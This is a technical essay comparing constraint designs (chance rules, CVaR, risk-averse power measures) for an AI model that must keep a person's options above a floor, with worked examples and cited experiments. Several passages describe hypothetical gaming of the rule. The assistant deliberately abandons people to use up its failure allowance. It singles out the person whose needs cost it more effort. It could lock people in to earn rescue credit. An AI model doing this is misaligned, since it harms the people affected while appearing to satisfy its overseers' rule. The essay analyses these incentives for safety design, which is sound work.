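How the assistant randomises also matters. Suppose it has one job that blocks the front door from the morning on and another that blocks the back door in the afternoon. Doing either job alone is safe because it leaves the person a way out, but doing both locks them in. If the assistant tosses a separate coin for each job, it does both in a quarter of episodes. The set of permitted policies is therefore not convex in these two probabilities. A point halfway between two permitted points can be forbidden, and a search that moves by small improvements can get stuck. If the assistant instead tosses one coin in the morning to choose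 between the two single-job plans, and then follows the chosen plan throughout, the person is never locked in. Schmid and colleagues blend whole plans in this way, which makes the trade-off between cost and safety convex again. The set permitted by an average floor can also be non-convex in the action probabilities, and using occupancy measures restores convexity in both cases.

An older way to avoid these difficulties is to add up the probability of being below the floor at each step and limit the sum. The sum is never smaller than the probability of at least one breach, so the limit also caps that probability, but Schmid and colleagues point out that it is conservative, especially over long horizons. If every collapse lasts 50 steps, the sum counts each one 50 times, and a 1 per cent limit allows collapses in at most 0.02 per cent of episodes.

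Counting breaches from a record requires a fixed rule for which states are below the floor. Capacity doesn't always provide one, because it depends on what the assistant would do next. A physical test works better. If the assistant holds a door shut when the person reaches for the handle, the log shows a shut door and the episode counts as a breach. But a physical test can miss an assistant that tosses a coin to decide the outcome each time the person presses one of two buttons, since no single outcome looks like a failure. Episodes must also end, because over an endless run a breach becomes certain under mild assumptions.

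### 0.9 bits and no bits count the same

The chance rule accepts C and rejects D because it ignores the depth of a breach. This matters because the assistant chooses its policy under the rule. Suppose a storm has just taken the person below 1 bit. The assistant can carry the furniture round the outside for 4 units of reward, which leaves the person with 0.9 bits, or stack it in the corridor for 10 units, which leaves the person with 0 bits. Since z is already 1, the constraint doesn't affect this choice, and the assistant stacks the furniture in the corridor for the higher reward.

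The chance rule also doesn't count how long a failure lasts. Once z has switched, nothing in the constraint gives the assistant a reason to open the doors again before the episode ends. A defender of the rule can reply that it is meant for clear failure states, where there is no 0.9 to lose. This is a good answer to the objection about depth, but it doesn't address duration. A person can be stuck in a lift for ten minutes or for a weekend, so even a clearly defined failure may still vary a great deal in how bad it is.

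A designer can set several floors, for example allowing at most 1 per cent of episodes to fall below 1 bit and at most 0.1 per cent below 0.1 bits, and have the record keep the lowest floor breached so far. An assistant that has let empowerment fall to 0.9 bits then still has a reason to keep it above 0.1 bits, though no reason to prevent a smaller fall between the two floors. The designer can also limit how often lock-ins last more than an hour.

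### Spending the allowance on purpose

The other problem with a permitted failure rate is that a good optimiser will fail on purpose when that lowers its average cost. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a single decision. One action costs nothing and always fails, while the other costs 1 and succeeds half of the time. The rule requires success in at least 25 per cent of runs. The only policy with the lowest average cost tosses a fair coin between the two actions, which gives exactly 25 per cent success at an average cost of one half. The deliberate failures lower the average because they cost nothing, but each successful run still costs 1, the same as if the policy always tried to succeed.

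The same thing happened in their simulations. A vehicle with noisy steering had 15 steps to cross a square and reach a target without touching an obstacle. Its cost was the sum of the speeds it chose, and it had to succeed with probability 0.6. For each of four courses, Schmid and colleagues computed the standard chance-constrained policy and a policy that minimises the cost of successful runs only, then simulated each 1,000 times. The table gives the average cost of a run.

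| Course | Standard policy, failed runs | Standard policy, successful runs | Safe-runs-only policy, failed runs | Safe-runs-only policy, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 | 16.38 | 6.85 | 16.23 |
| Simple with a slit | 0.68 | 16.23 | 6.75 | 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 0.72 | 13.30 | 6.83 | 12.63 |
| Balls | 0.73 | 9.21 | 4.10 | 7.04 |

Under the standard policy, a failed run has a cost below 1, against 9 to 16 for a successful one, because the failing vehicles mostly stayed near the start instead of seriously attempting the course. The vehicles that did set out took cautious routes. Under the alternative policy, vehicles failed because they passed close to obstacles and sometimes hit them, but the cost of a successful run was 1 to 24 per cent lower. The alternative policy's average cost over all runs was higher on every course, as expected, because the standard policy minimises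 that average. On the course with the slit, Schmid and colleagues also varied the required success rate. Under the standard policy, this changed how many vehicles stayed behind but not the cost of a successful run.

In the one-decision example, applied to an assistant, keeping a person's way out clear takes one unit of effort and works in 99.5 per cent of episodes. Making no effort always leaves the person locked in. If lock-ins are allowed in 1 per cent of episodes, the policy that takes the least effort tries in about 99.5 per cent of episodes, which reduces the assistant's effort by half of one per cent. Out of 10,000 people, about 50 end up locked in by accident and about 50 more because the assistant didn't try. The total is within the allowance, so an inspector counting lock-ins would correctly conclude that the assistant had kept to the rule.

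The assistant also has a reason to choose whose control it lets collapse. Accidents use up half of the collapses it is allowed. If one person in two hundred needs a wider passage, and keeping that passage clear takes twenty times the effort, the assistant saves the most effort by using the other half to let that person's control collapse every time.

### Would counting only safe runs protect a person?

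Schmid and colleagues fix this by giving each run a weight between 0 and 1. Only runs with positive weight contribute to the cost, and only successes with positive weight count towards the required success rate. Every failed run gets weight 0, so failing at low cost no longer improves the score. Some high-cost successful runs also get weight 0, because if only failed runs were excluded, a policy could crash during a high-cost run to keep its cost from counting. To solve the problem, the augmented state has to hold the cost so far as well as the record of failure.

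In the one-decision example this produces a tie. Always trying, with half weight on each success, scores the same as tossing the coin with full weight, but succeeds twice as often. Schmid and colleagues add a second optimisation to pick the safest of the tied policies, though they found no measurable ties in problems with more steps. As written, the second optimisation seems to count only weighted successes, which would leave this tie unbroken. Counting every success breaks it in favour of always trying. With the tie broken this way, the remedy has the assistant always make the effort, which results in about 50 lock-ins among its 10,000 people instead of 100.

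So the remedy does remove the motive for giving up on people, but it is harder to justify here than for vehicles. Schmid and colleagues argue that the fuel cost of an aeroplane that crashed is irrelevant. Furniture that the assistant moved past a locked-in person, however, has still reached the van, and whoever wanted it moved may care about that a good deal. Leaving such runs out of the score gives no credit for work that took away somebody's way out. A designer may want that, but it is a moral choice that doesn't follow from the task.

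If the task score consists only of positive rewards, a designer can easily implement the choice without weights by giving zero to any episode with a breach. Stacking furniture in the corridor then earns nothing, while carrying it round the outside earns 4 a step. If the score also contains penalties, the earlier problem returns, because an assistant with a negative score could raise it to zero by locking someone in.

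What happens after a breach is harder to carry over, because a crash ends the run, whereas somebody can still let a locked-in person out. Under the standard rule, an assistant that has breached the floor pursues only the task. Under the remedy, the rest of the episode has no weight, so the assistant has no reason either to open the door or to keep it shut. The designer would have to add an instruction to restore the person's options. It would have to be a tie-breaker, because a reward for rescuing people could make it worthwhile to lock them in first. The person who needs the wider passage is in a similar position. The remedy removes the incentive to give up on them, but their episodes may be among the demanding ones with weight 0, and then only the tie-breaker protects them. None of this has been tested with a person's options as the quantity at stake.

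### Certifying the probability while learning

Dynamic programming with a breach record requires a model of how the world responds to each action. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, ask what an assistant can guarantee when it has to learn this model from samples. Their constraint allows the discounted total of some penalty to exceed a budget in at most a share α of episodes. If the penalty is lost bits, this is a chance rule on the total loss in an episode rather than on the lowest point reached. Losing 3 bits uses up the budget faster than losing a tenth of a bit, so the depth and duration of a loss matter until the budget is used up.

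In place of a yes/no record, the augmented state holds the remaining budget m and the time t. For a given policy, let q(s, m, t) be the probability that the budget runs out from here. If the policy takes action a, and w is the discounted cost of that action,

q(s, m, t) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) q(s′, m − w, t + 1),

where the sum runs over possible next states s′, and at the last step q is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise. To keep the table finite, Lu and Yi cut the episode off once the later costs can add up to no more than a small allowance, and they take that allowance off the starting budget in advance. They also round the starting budget down and each charge up. The table may therefore count too many breaches, but never too few.

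The transition probabilities P are unknown, so the learner draws samples for every combination of state and action and keeps all the probabilities that fit them reasonably well. At each step of the recursion, it uses the ones that make a breach most likely. The result is the certificate, an upper bound on the true breach probability. The same samples work for every policy, including one the learner picks after looking at the data. Testing policies one by one would need far more samples, since the number of candidates can grow exponentially.

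Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed is proportional to

|S||A| · [1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)],

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, ε is the acceptable shortfall in reward, and ρ is the safety margin that the policy used for comparison keeps below the limit. Halving the margin quadruples the second term. Lu and Yi prove that no learner can improve on this dependence in the worst case. Their guarantee assumes that each action has only a few possible outcomes and that some planner can find the best certified policy. The second assumption is a strong one, because choosing the best deterministic policy under a budget is NP-hard even when the world is known and contains no chance. They show this by turning the knapsack problem into such a choice: at each step the policy takes or skips an item, its value is the reward and its weight is the cost.

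In a small synthetic test with a limit of 13 per cent, the method returned no policy at 500 or 1,000 samples per combination, returned one in 30 of 150 trials at 2,000, and always returned one at 5,000 or more. Every policy it returned was within the limit. With 8 million samples, its reward came within 0.1 per cent of the best deterministic policy's. A rival method that limited the average cost tightly enough to guarantee the same 13 per cent earned a reward 11 per cent below the best. On a simulated power grid with a battery and a limit of 15 per cent, the rival did only about 0.2 per cent worse. Breaches are common in the data at limits this loose, but they wouldn't be at a limit of 1 per cent.

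Lu and Yi use a simpler check for policies that learn directly from episodes, without a model. They run the finished policy on fresh episodes and accept it only if the observed breach rate plus a margin is within the limit. Their example took 602,267 episodes, and the budget ran out 12.6 per cent of the time.

To apply either method to empowerment, one would need a loss, measured in bits, that is defined for each state and action and doesn't change with the assistant's policy. One would also have to choose the discount carefully. In the synthetic test, γ is 0.95, a failure counts as a loss of 1 and the limit is 0.5, so a failure at step 14 or later is discounted to less than half and never breaks the limit. A certificate also bounds how often failures happen without distinguishing accidents from choices. In a numerical search for the best randomised policy in that test, Lu and Yi found one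 that earned 2.4 per cent more than the best deterministic policy and breached the limit in 13 per cent of episodes, the maximum allowed.

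## The case for limiting the average of the worst outcomes

A limit on CVaR, unlike a chance constraint, gives the assistant a reason to leave a person with 0.9 bits rather than none once a storm has pushed them below the floor. If that episode is among the worst 100 of 10,000, leaving the person with nothing lowers the tail average by 0.009 bits. Replacing a milder episode with another bad one also lowers the average, so the frequency and depth of shortfalls both count against the same limit.

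How far empowerment falls matters because somebody who can still choose between two doors can usually leave or get help, while somebody with no choice can't. The mathematics of CVaR applies to any random score, including empowerment measured in bits, but the experiments are about shopping and advertising.

### Why separate scores should add up safely

Finance researchers call a measure of risk coherent if it has four properties. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, credit Georg Pflug with proving that CVaR has them. Three are to be expected of a score in bits. An assistant that leaves the person with at least as much empowerment as a rival does in every circumstance can't score lower than the rival. Adding half a bit to every episode raises the score by half a bit, and doubling every outcome doubles the score.

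Value-at-risk lacks the fourth property, which for a floor means that the tail average of a sum is never less than the sum of the tail averages. Suppose a person can choose among eight doors and, separately, among eight people to telephone. Each choice is worth 3 bits, for a total of 6. The assistant's work blocks the doors in 0.8 per cent of episodes and, independently, the telephone in 0.8 per cent.

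An inspector using value-at-risk at 1 per cent would find nothing wrong with either the doors or the telephone, because the 101st worst of 10,000 episodes still has all 3 bits for each. Adding the two results gives 6 bits. But at least one of the two choices fails in 1.59 per cent of episodes, so the 101st worst episode for the pair has only 3 bits. With CVaR, each choice scores 0.6 bits, which adds up to 1.2. The pair's true CVaR is 2.98 bits, because both choices fail together in less than one episode in 10,000. The sum of the separate CVaR scores is a lower bound on the pair's score, and it would be exact if the doors and the telephone always failed together. This is useful if different teams or assistants are responsible for different parts of a person's life.

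CVaR is also concave in X, because averaging two scores means adding them and halving the result. If an assistant could blend two ways of working so that every episode's score came out halfway between their scores, the blend's tail average would be at least halfway between their tail averages. Concavity rules out local maxima that are lower than the overall maximum. Rockafellar and Uryasev point out that value-at-risk can have many of these, which makes it hard to optimise.

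Tossing a coin between two policies is a different kind of blend, and it can break a CVaR limit that both policies satisfy. Suppose one policy always leaves the person 1 bit, and another leaves 3 bits in 99.4 per cent of episodes and none in the rest. Their averages over the worst 1 per cent are 1 bit and 1.2 bits, so both satisfy a 1-bit limit. An assistant that tosses a fair coin between them before each episode leaves the person no bits in 0.3 per cent of episodes. The remaining 0.7 per cent of its tail is at 1 bit, so its average is 0.7 bits and it fails. Under a chance rule, the coin toss would still pass if both policies did, because its breach probability is the average of theirs. Concavity in X is an advantage of CVaR, but it doesn't make the search for a policy easy.

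### A formula for the tail average

Computing CVaR from its definition means finding the worst episodes first and averaging them afterwards. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula that does both at once. They wrote it for losses, and for a floor it becomes

CVaR_α(X) = max over ν of { ν − E[(ν − X)⁺]/α },

where (ν − X)⁺ is the shortfall below ν, or zero if there is none.

To see why it works, start with a low ν and raise it slightly. The first term grows by the same amount. The expected shortfall grows by that amount times the share of episodes below ν, and the formula divides this by α. As long as fewer than a share α of episodes lie below ν, raising it pays, and once more than α do, it doesn't. The maximum is therefore at the edge of the tail, the α-quantile q(α). With ν there, only the tail has any shortfall, and

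E[(ν − X)⁺] = αν − ∫₀^α q(u) du.

Dividing by α and subtracting from ν leaves (1/α)∫₀^α q(u) du, which is the definition of CVaR.

Assistant C leaves the person 3 bits in 99.2 per cent of episodes and none in 0.8 per cent. With ν = 3 and α = 1 per cent, the expected shortfall is 0.008 × 3 = 0.024 bits. Dividing by 0.01 gives 2.4, and 3 − 2.4 = 0.6 bits, which matches the average of the worst 100 episodes worked out by hand. Setting ν to 2 gives 0.4 bits, and setting it to 3.1 gives −9.3 bits because every 3-bit episode then counts as a shortfall. The 1999 proof assumes a score that varies smoothly, whereas C's takes only two values. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, by the same two researchers, covers such cases and shows that CVaR is coherent there too.

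Because the formula takes a maximum, any other ν gives too low a figure. A designer who picks the wrong ν may reject a good policy but will never accept a bad one. Fixing ν also turns the limit into one on an ordinary expectation, which removes the problem with coin tosses. The two policies in the example above passed only because they used different values of ν, 1 for the first and 3 for the second. A designer can solve the problem for a range of fixed values of ν and keep the best result, though the assistant then needs a record of how low the person's empowerment has already fallen.

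### A hundredfold error in the model

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proves that the tail average (CVaR) of a discounted cost is also the highest average cost that an adversary could cause by changing the probabilities in the assistant's model of the world. The adversary's changes along any one episode, multiplied together, can make that episode at most 1/α times as likely as before.

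For C at α = 1 per cent, the adversary makes each collapse 100 times as likely, which raises the share of episodes that collapse from 0.8 to 80 per cent. The other 20 per cent keep their 3 bits, so the average is again 0.6 bits. A limit on CVaR is therefore also a floor on the average that must hold even if the model understates the probability of bad episodes a hundredfold. Models of what people can do in their own homes are likely to contain errors, so this robustness may be a better argument for CVaR than its coherence. If the model gives an event such as a jammed door zero probability, however, the limit doesn't protect against it, because 100 times zero is still zero.

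### The tightest convex substitute for a chance constraint

A CVaR limit is one of several safe approximations of a chance constraint, and Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, asked which is the least conservative.

A chance rule in effect charges 1 for a breach and 0 for anything else, then limits the average charge to α. The jump from 0 to 1 is what makes such rules hard to optimise. Nemirovski and Shapiro replace it with a convex curve ψ that never goes below zero, never decreases as the shortfall grows, equals 1 at the floor and exceeds 1 beneath it. For any scale t > 0,

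P(X < b) ≤ E[ψ((b − X)/t)],

because the curve charges at least 1 for every breach and never a negative amount. Keeping the right-hand side at or below α therefore enforces the chance rule. The lower the curve, the less it overcharges. But a convex curve lies on or above its tangent, so ψ(z) is at least 1 + az, where a is its slope at zero. It is also at least 0, and the slope only changes the scale. The lowest curve that qualifies is ψ(z) = max(0, 1 + z). Setting ν = b + t and rearranging turns the requirement into

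ν − E[(ν − X)⁺]/α ≥ b,

which is the CVaR rule.

With a floor of 1 bit and ν = 3, the charge is (3 − X)/2. This is 0 for an episode at 3 bits, 1 at exactly 1 bit, 1.05 at 0.9 bits and 1.5 for a complete collapse. Dividing the 1 per cent allowance by 1.5 gives the 0.67 per cent limit on complete collapses from the earlier comparison of the two rules.

CVaR is thus the tightest approximation one can build from a single curve of this kind. *CVaR Proxies for Minimizing Scenario-Based Value-at-Risk* cites the result without that qualification, as showing that CVaR is the best conservative convex approximation. To guarantee convexity, empowerment has to be a concave function of the decision, and the decision must not change the odds of the random events. These conditions fit an assistant that decides once, before the weather turns, how much furniture to leave in the corridor, but not a policy,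 which influences what happens next at every step. For a policy, meeting the CVaR rule still guarantees meeting the chance rule, because that part of the argument uses neither condition, but the problem may not be convex.

Sometimes the approximation gives nothing away. Suppose a designer knows only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of X, and wants the rule to hold for every distribution that fits them. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2022), in *Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constraints*, report that the two rules then coincide, provided that the designer chooses certain scaling factors optimally when there are several constraints. With a single floor, both rules reduce to

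μ − σ√((1 − α)/α) ≥ b.

At α = 1 per cent, the mean must be almost ten standard deviations above the floor, so both rules are very demanding for somebody who knows this little.

Engineers weigh the stricter rule differently depending on how bad a failure would be. Brudermüller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *CC-VPSTO*, describe CVaR limits as more conservative than chance limits but smooth and convex, so off-the-shelf software can handle them. They still chose a chance constraint for a robot arm that reaches across a conveyor belt past a moving box, because they wanted speed and the violations they had in mind were "undesirable but not catastrophic". Their score, like X, records the worst moment of a run. A person losing every option is closer to a catastrophe than a robot arm bumping a box, so by the same reasoning the extra caution is easier to justify for empowerment.

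### Learning a policy under the limit

*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) combines the formula with an adjustable weight λ, much as the training loop for an average floor does. With the signs reversed to set a floor of d bits on the tail average, one round of the algorithm goes as follows.

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes. Record the total reward R and the person's score X for each.
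2. Adjust ν. If less than a share α of the episodes scored ν or lower, raise it. If more did, lower it.
3. Adjust the policy. Give each episode the mark R − (λ/α)(ν − X)⁺, and make the choices that led to high marks more likely.
4. Adjust λ. Estimate the tail average as ν minus the mean shortfall divided by α. Raise λ if the estimate is below d, and otherwise lower it, but never below zero.

If λ settles at its preset ceiling, the algorithm doubles the ceiling and continues. Chow and colleagues score an episode by a discounted total, but these steps need only one number per episode, so the episode's lowest point also works.

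Step 3 makes the assistant's decisions depend on how far the person's empowerment falls below ν. With λ at 0.1 and α at 1 per cent, each bit of shortfall subtracts 10 units of reward. Suppose the person has dropped below ν in the storm, and one step of work remains. Stacking the furniture earns 6 units more than carrying it round the outside, but it lowers the person's empowerment by another 0.9 bits, a penalty of 9 units, so the assistant carries the furniture round the outside.

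The step sizes for all three adjustments shrink during training, fastest for λ and slowest for ν. As a result, ν settles at the edge of the current policy's tail before the policy changes noticeably, and the policy settles before λ does. Chow and colleagues use this difference in speed to prove that the algorithm converges, with probability 1, to a locally optimal policy, one that no small change improves, though a much better policy may exist elsewhere. The zero-gap theorem gives a stronger guarantee for an average floor, at least when the learner can represent every policy.

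Montenegro and colleagues also adapt their algorithm for average limits to CVaR, but the assumption behind its convergence proof is harder to justify for a CVaR limit, where ν changes with the policy.

### Shopping and advertising

Chow and colleagues tested their methods on two problems. The experiments date from 2015 and are now mostly of historical interest, but they compare CVaR with a chance limit on the same task.

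In the first, a buyer has 20 steps to buy an item initially priced at 1. At each step the price doubles with probability 0.65 or halves with probability 0.35. Waiting costs 0.1 a step, the maximum price is 5, and γ is 0.95. One limit capped the average cost of the worst 5 per cent of runs at 3. The other allowed at most 5 per cent of runs to cost 3 or more. Some learners updated their policies after whole batches of runs, others at every step, with the running cost as part of the state. Chow and colleagues then ran each finished policy 10,000 times to measure its cost, so lower results are better.

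| Learner | Limit | Average cost | 95th percentile | Average of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | None | 1.177 | 4.005 | 4.464 |
| Batch | CVaR | 1.997 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Batch | Chance | 1.994 | 2.000 | 2.058 |
| Stepwise | None | 1.113 | 3.220 | 3.331 |
| Stepwise | CVaR | 1.343 | 1.290 | 2.208 |
| Stepwise, second version | CVaR | 1.326 | 1.283 | 2.145 |
| Stepwise | Chance | 1.817 | 2.300 | 4.006 |

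The stepwise learner with a chance limit illustrates the argument for CVaR. Its 95th-percentile cost was 2.3, well within the limit, but the average cost of its worst 5 per cent of runs was 4.006, higher than for the stepwise learner with no limit. The CVaR versions reduced that average to about 2.2. However, the batch learners reached almost the same policy under either limit, so the chance rule doesn't always lead to such costly worst runs. The stepwise chance learner also had a higher average cost across all runs than its CVaR counterparts, which suggests that it had got stuck on a poor policy.

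All the CVaR learners were more cautious than the limit required. The batch version reduced its tail average to 2 when the limit allowed 3, and its average cost rose by 70 per cent. Chow and colleagues attribute this to local optima. They suggest mixing the cautious policy with the unconstrained one to bring the tail average up to the limit, which works because the tail average changes gradually with the mixing odds. Every learner also seems to have missed an easy answer. The price started at 1, and a buyer who accepted it immediately would have beaten all seven policies on both average cost and tail average. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how much a tail limit must raise the average cost.

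The second experiment used a simulator that Adobe had trained on data from a large company's website. At each of 15 visits, the learner used 31 features of the user to choose among four classes of advertisement. It scored 1 for a click, with γ = 0.98. The CVaR limit required a tail average of at least 0.12 clicks. With the limit, the batch learner's tail average rose from 0.037 to 0.126, while its overall average fell from 0.396 to 0.287. The stepwise learner's tail average rose from 0 to 0.137, and its overall average fell from 0.581 to 0.253.

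These tail figures can't be averages over the worst 5 per cent of users, even though the stated tail level is 0.05. A user who clicks at all scores at least 0.98¹⁴, or 0.75. If the worst 5 per cent had an average above zero, more than 95 per cent of users would have clicked at least once, and the overall average would be above 0.7. The figures do fit an average over the worst 95 per cent. If so, the limit protected nearly everybody's ordinary experience instead of guarding against rare failures. Some papers use α for the size of the tail, and others use it for everything outside the tail. A floor on human empowerment that used the wrong convention would look strict but hardly restrict collapses.

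### Trading within the tail

An average floor lets good episodes make up for collapses, and a limit on the average of the worst outcomes allows the same thing within the tail. Suppose an assistant leaves the person with 0 bits in 0.2 per cent of episodes and 1.5 bits in the next-worst 0.8 per cent. The average over the worst 1 per cent is 1.2 bits, so the assistant passes a 1-bit limit even though it leaves 20 people in 10,000 with 0 bits. An assistant that left people with 0.95 bits throughout the tail, and never less, would fail the same limit.

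Defenders of CVaR can add a second limit further out in the tail, such as requiring the worst 0.1 per cent of episodes to average at least 0.5 bits. The first assistant fails this limit because all of those episodes are at zero. If its other bad episodes stayed at 1.5 bits, it would have to cut collapses from 0.2 to 0.067 per cent of episodes to pass. The second assistant satisfies the new limit easily, and would pass both if the designer lowered the original limit to 0.9 bits.

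A designer could also add an average floor, and require an average of at least 2.5 bits over all outcomes, 1 bit over the worst 1 per cent and half a bit over the worst 0.1 per cent. The overall average covers small everyday losses, which a tail limit can miss entirely. Each tail limit needs its own ν, and every limit needs its own Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm of Montenegro and colleagues handles several constraints at once, so it is a natural starting point. Within the worst 0.1 per cent, higher empowerment in some outcomes can still offset lower empowerment in others, but on a smaller scale.

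Another remedy is to change the score. Measured in bits, every halving of the person's options is an equal loss, even though going from two rooms to one takes away their last choice. If the designer scores each episode by the square root of its bits, the first assistant fails because its tail average is 0.98, just below the 1 that a steady 1 bit would score. Someone still has to decide how steeply the score should fall near zero, because CVaR doesn't determine that.

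### Choosing α

It also doesn't determine how large the tail should be. C scores 0 bits at α = 0.8 per cent, 0.6 at 1 per cent, 1.8 at 2 per cent and 2.52 at 5 per cent. With the same collapses, it fails a 1-bit limit when α is 1 per cent and passes when α is 1.2 per cent.

Rockafellar and Uryasev mention 10, 5 and 1 per cent as the usual choices, but those are conventions for investment portfolios. Stanford University's lecture slides *Chance Constrained Optimization* list the same three levels and call a confidence level of 99.9 per cent "meaningless" unless one is sure about the tails of the distribution. The same caution applies to the extra limit at 0.1 per cent, because an assistant will have seen few episodes that bad.

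A chance rule needs an α too, and an average floor avoids the choice only by fixing α at 100 per cent. CVaR at least lets the designer base α on an engineer's estimate of how many times more often collapses could happen than the model predicts. If the estimate is twenty, α should be no larger than 5 per cent. Engineers can debate that estimate with evidence, but how much empowerment a person should keep in those conditions, and how much help they should give up for it, remains a value judgement.

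### When there is no depth to measure

CVaR has least to offer where the chance rule works best. Suppose the score is 1 if the person can get out of the building and 0 if they can't, and a share p of episodes end in a lock-in. As long as p is at most α, the tail average is 1 − p/α. Requiring it to be at least d means

p ≤ α(1 − d),

which is a chance constraint with a smaller allowance. A limit of 0.8 on the worst 1 per cent allows lock-ins in 0.2 per cent of episodes. So does a limit of 0.9 on the worst 2 per cent. Stating the 0.2 per cent directly would be clearer, and easier for an inspector to check.

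Limiting the average of the worst outcomes also allows deliberate failures. In the earlier example, accidents locked in about 50 of 10,000 people, and the 1 per cent chance rule let the assistant give up on about 50 more. If a person has 3 bits with a way out and none without, requiring the worst 1 per cent to average at least 1 bit allows about 67 lock-ins, so the assistant can still give up on about 17 people. That number is smaller only because the rule allows about 67 lock-ins in total instead of 100.

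The objection is correct for pure yes/no events, but few lock-ins are of that kind, because they differ in length. A designer can account for this by scoring each day as the share of it during which the person could get out. Ten minutes in a stuck lift gives 0.993 and a whole day gives 0. Requiring an average score of at least 0.8 over the worst 1 per cent of days then allows a ten-minute lock-in on every one of those days, but a day-long lock-in on only a fifth of them. This scoring also gives the assistant a reason to let somebody out, since every further hour locked in lowers the score. It gives no reason to lock them in first, because a day with a rescue never scores higher than a day without a lock-in.

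## The case for pricing risk inside the power measure or allowing no breach

The average, chance and CVaR rules all need a floor in bits, and the last two also need a tail level α. A designer can avoid choosing either by building risk aversion into the measure of power, so that an assistant with less certain effects scores lower. A stricter designer can keep the floor and set α to zero, so that no episode may breach it.

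### From goals to long-term power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed an assistant whose only task is to raise human power. Their revised theory of 2026 defines this power in stages. The first stages are a person's capabilities C(g), estimated from a model of how people act, including their mistakes, and individual power I, measured in bits. Present power P combines the individual power of everyone affected, with extra weight on those who have least. For one person, P is ξI, where ξ is a positive constant.

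The next stage covers time. Each moment carries a charge of 2^(−ηP), which is 1 when P is zero and shrinks quickly as P grows. The charges add up, with later ones counting for less:

Y = Σ γᵘ 2^(−ηPᵤ), where u counts steps from now.

The power of a whole course of events is T = −log₂ Y. The last stage covers chance, and gives long-term power:

L = −log₂ E[Y^ρ].

The constants η and ρ are positive too. A larger η makes the assistant more averse to unevenness over time, and a larger ρ makes it more averse to uncertainty.

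The last stage is based on five axioms. L may depend only on the probability distribution of T. It must increase continuously and strictly with T. If two prospects share a possible outcome with the same probability, replacing that outcome with another in both must not change which prospect is better (independence). Multiplying all capabilities by a common factor, as a general delay would, must not change any ranking. For one person and one step, the power of two unconnected situations taken together must equal the sum of their separate powers.

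The first three axioms make L depend on the average of some function of T. A general delay subtracts a constant from T, and only linear and exponential functions preserve every ranking under such shifts. The axioms therefore allow three forms: a plain average, one that favours gambles and one that avoids them. Heitzig and Potham choose the last so that the assistant has a reason to reduce uncertainty. Their 2025 version took plain expectations over what happens next and relied on the curved charge for risk aversion, which corresponds to ρ = 1.

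The tail rules break these axioms. A chance rule counts 0.9 bits the same as none, so it doesn't rise strictly with power. CVaR violates independence, as the earlier coin toss between two policies shows. One policy scores 1.2 bits and the other a steady 1 bit, so under independence a coin toss between them should score more than 1 bit, but it scores only 0.7. Defenders of CVaR can reply that a limit only has to separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones, and that independence is an axiom for rankings.

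### What the four assistants are worth

With one person and one step, Y^ρ reduces to 2^(−kX), where X is the person's power in bits and k = ξηρ. The sure equivalent is the steady number of bits that would give the same L:

−(1/k) log₂ E[2^(−kX)].

With assistant A, 2 per cent of cases are collapses. At k = 1, the charge is 1/8 for 3 bits and 1 for none, so the average charge is 0.98/8 + 0.02 = 0.1425, and A is worth 2.81 bits. At k = 4, the charge for 3 bits drops to 1/4096 while the charge for none is still 1. The collapses then make up nearly all of the average, and A is worth 1.41 bits.

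| Assistant | Mean of X (k close to 0) | Sure equivalent at k = 1 | Sure equivalent at k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.94 | 2.81 | 1.41 |
| B | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| C | 2.98 | 2.92 | 1.73 |
| D | 2.94 | 2.86 | 2.13 |

B, which always leaves 2.4 bits, comes last at k = 1 and first at k = 4. It overtakes A at about k = 2, and D overtakes C at nearly the same value. In a small gridworld experiment, Heitzig and Potham used ξ = 1 and η = 1.1, so k = 1.1, and A still ranks above B. Their simulated robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the person's way in all five training runs. Those runs all used the same constants, so they provide no evidence about which k to choose.

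A better way to choose k is to ask what risk of collapse one would accept to raise a person from a steady 2.4 bits to 3. Setting k = 1 means accepting a risk of up to 7.4 per cent, and setting k = 4 means accepting up to about 0.1 per cent. Choosing k = 1 looks reckless if a collapse is permanent.

When k is high enough, good episodes do little to offset bad ones. If a share p of episodes ends at zero bits, the average charge is at least p, so the sure equivalent is at most log₂(1/p)/k, however many rooms the other episodes offer. For A at k = 4, this ceiling is 1.41 bits, which A has already reached. Increasing the rooms in A's good episodes from 8 to 64 would add less than a hundredth of a bit, whereas the same change doubled C's CVaR.

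Under the delay axiom, however, adding the same number of bits to every outcome doesn't change rankings. Somebody who accepts a 7.4 per cent risk of falling to zero in order to go from 2.4 bits to 3 must therefore also accept a 7.4 per cent risk of falling to 3 bits in order to go from 5.4 to 6. The unlucky person has no choice left in the first case, but in the second can still choose among 8 rooms instead of 64. This is awkward because a floor is meant to distinguish these cases, and this measure can't do so for a single person.

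### Why ρ = 1 is easier to compute

A Bellman equation gives the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that may follow. When ρ = 1, long-term power has one, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

2^(−L(s)) = 2^(−ηP(s)) + γ E[2^(−L(s′))].

At ρ = 2, squaring the sum produces a cross term that contains the average of the later charges. The next state's L gives only the average of their square, so L alone isn't enough to continue the calculation.

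At the convenient value ρ = 1, the assistant minimises an ordinary discounted average of charges, which is the same whether it blocks the corridor in one step out of six or throughout one episode in six. Setting ρ to 2 separates the two cases. If ξη = 1 and γ is close to 1, the average of Y² is about two and a half times as high when the loss is concentrated in one episode. But then another hour without options adds more to the penalty for a person who has already had a bad morning, so the best plan needs a running total of past charges. L covers only charges from the present state onward, so an assistant that recalculates it at noon ignores the morning and may abandon the plan that looked best at dawn.

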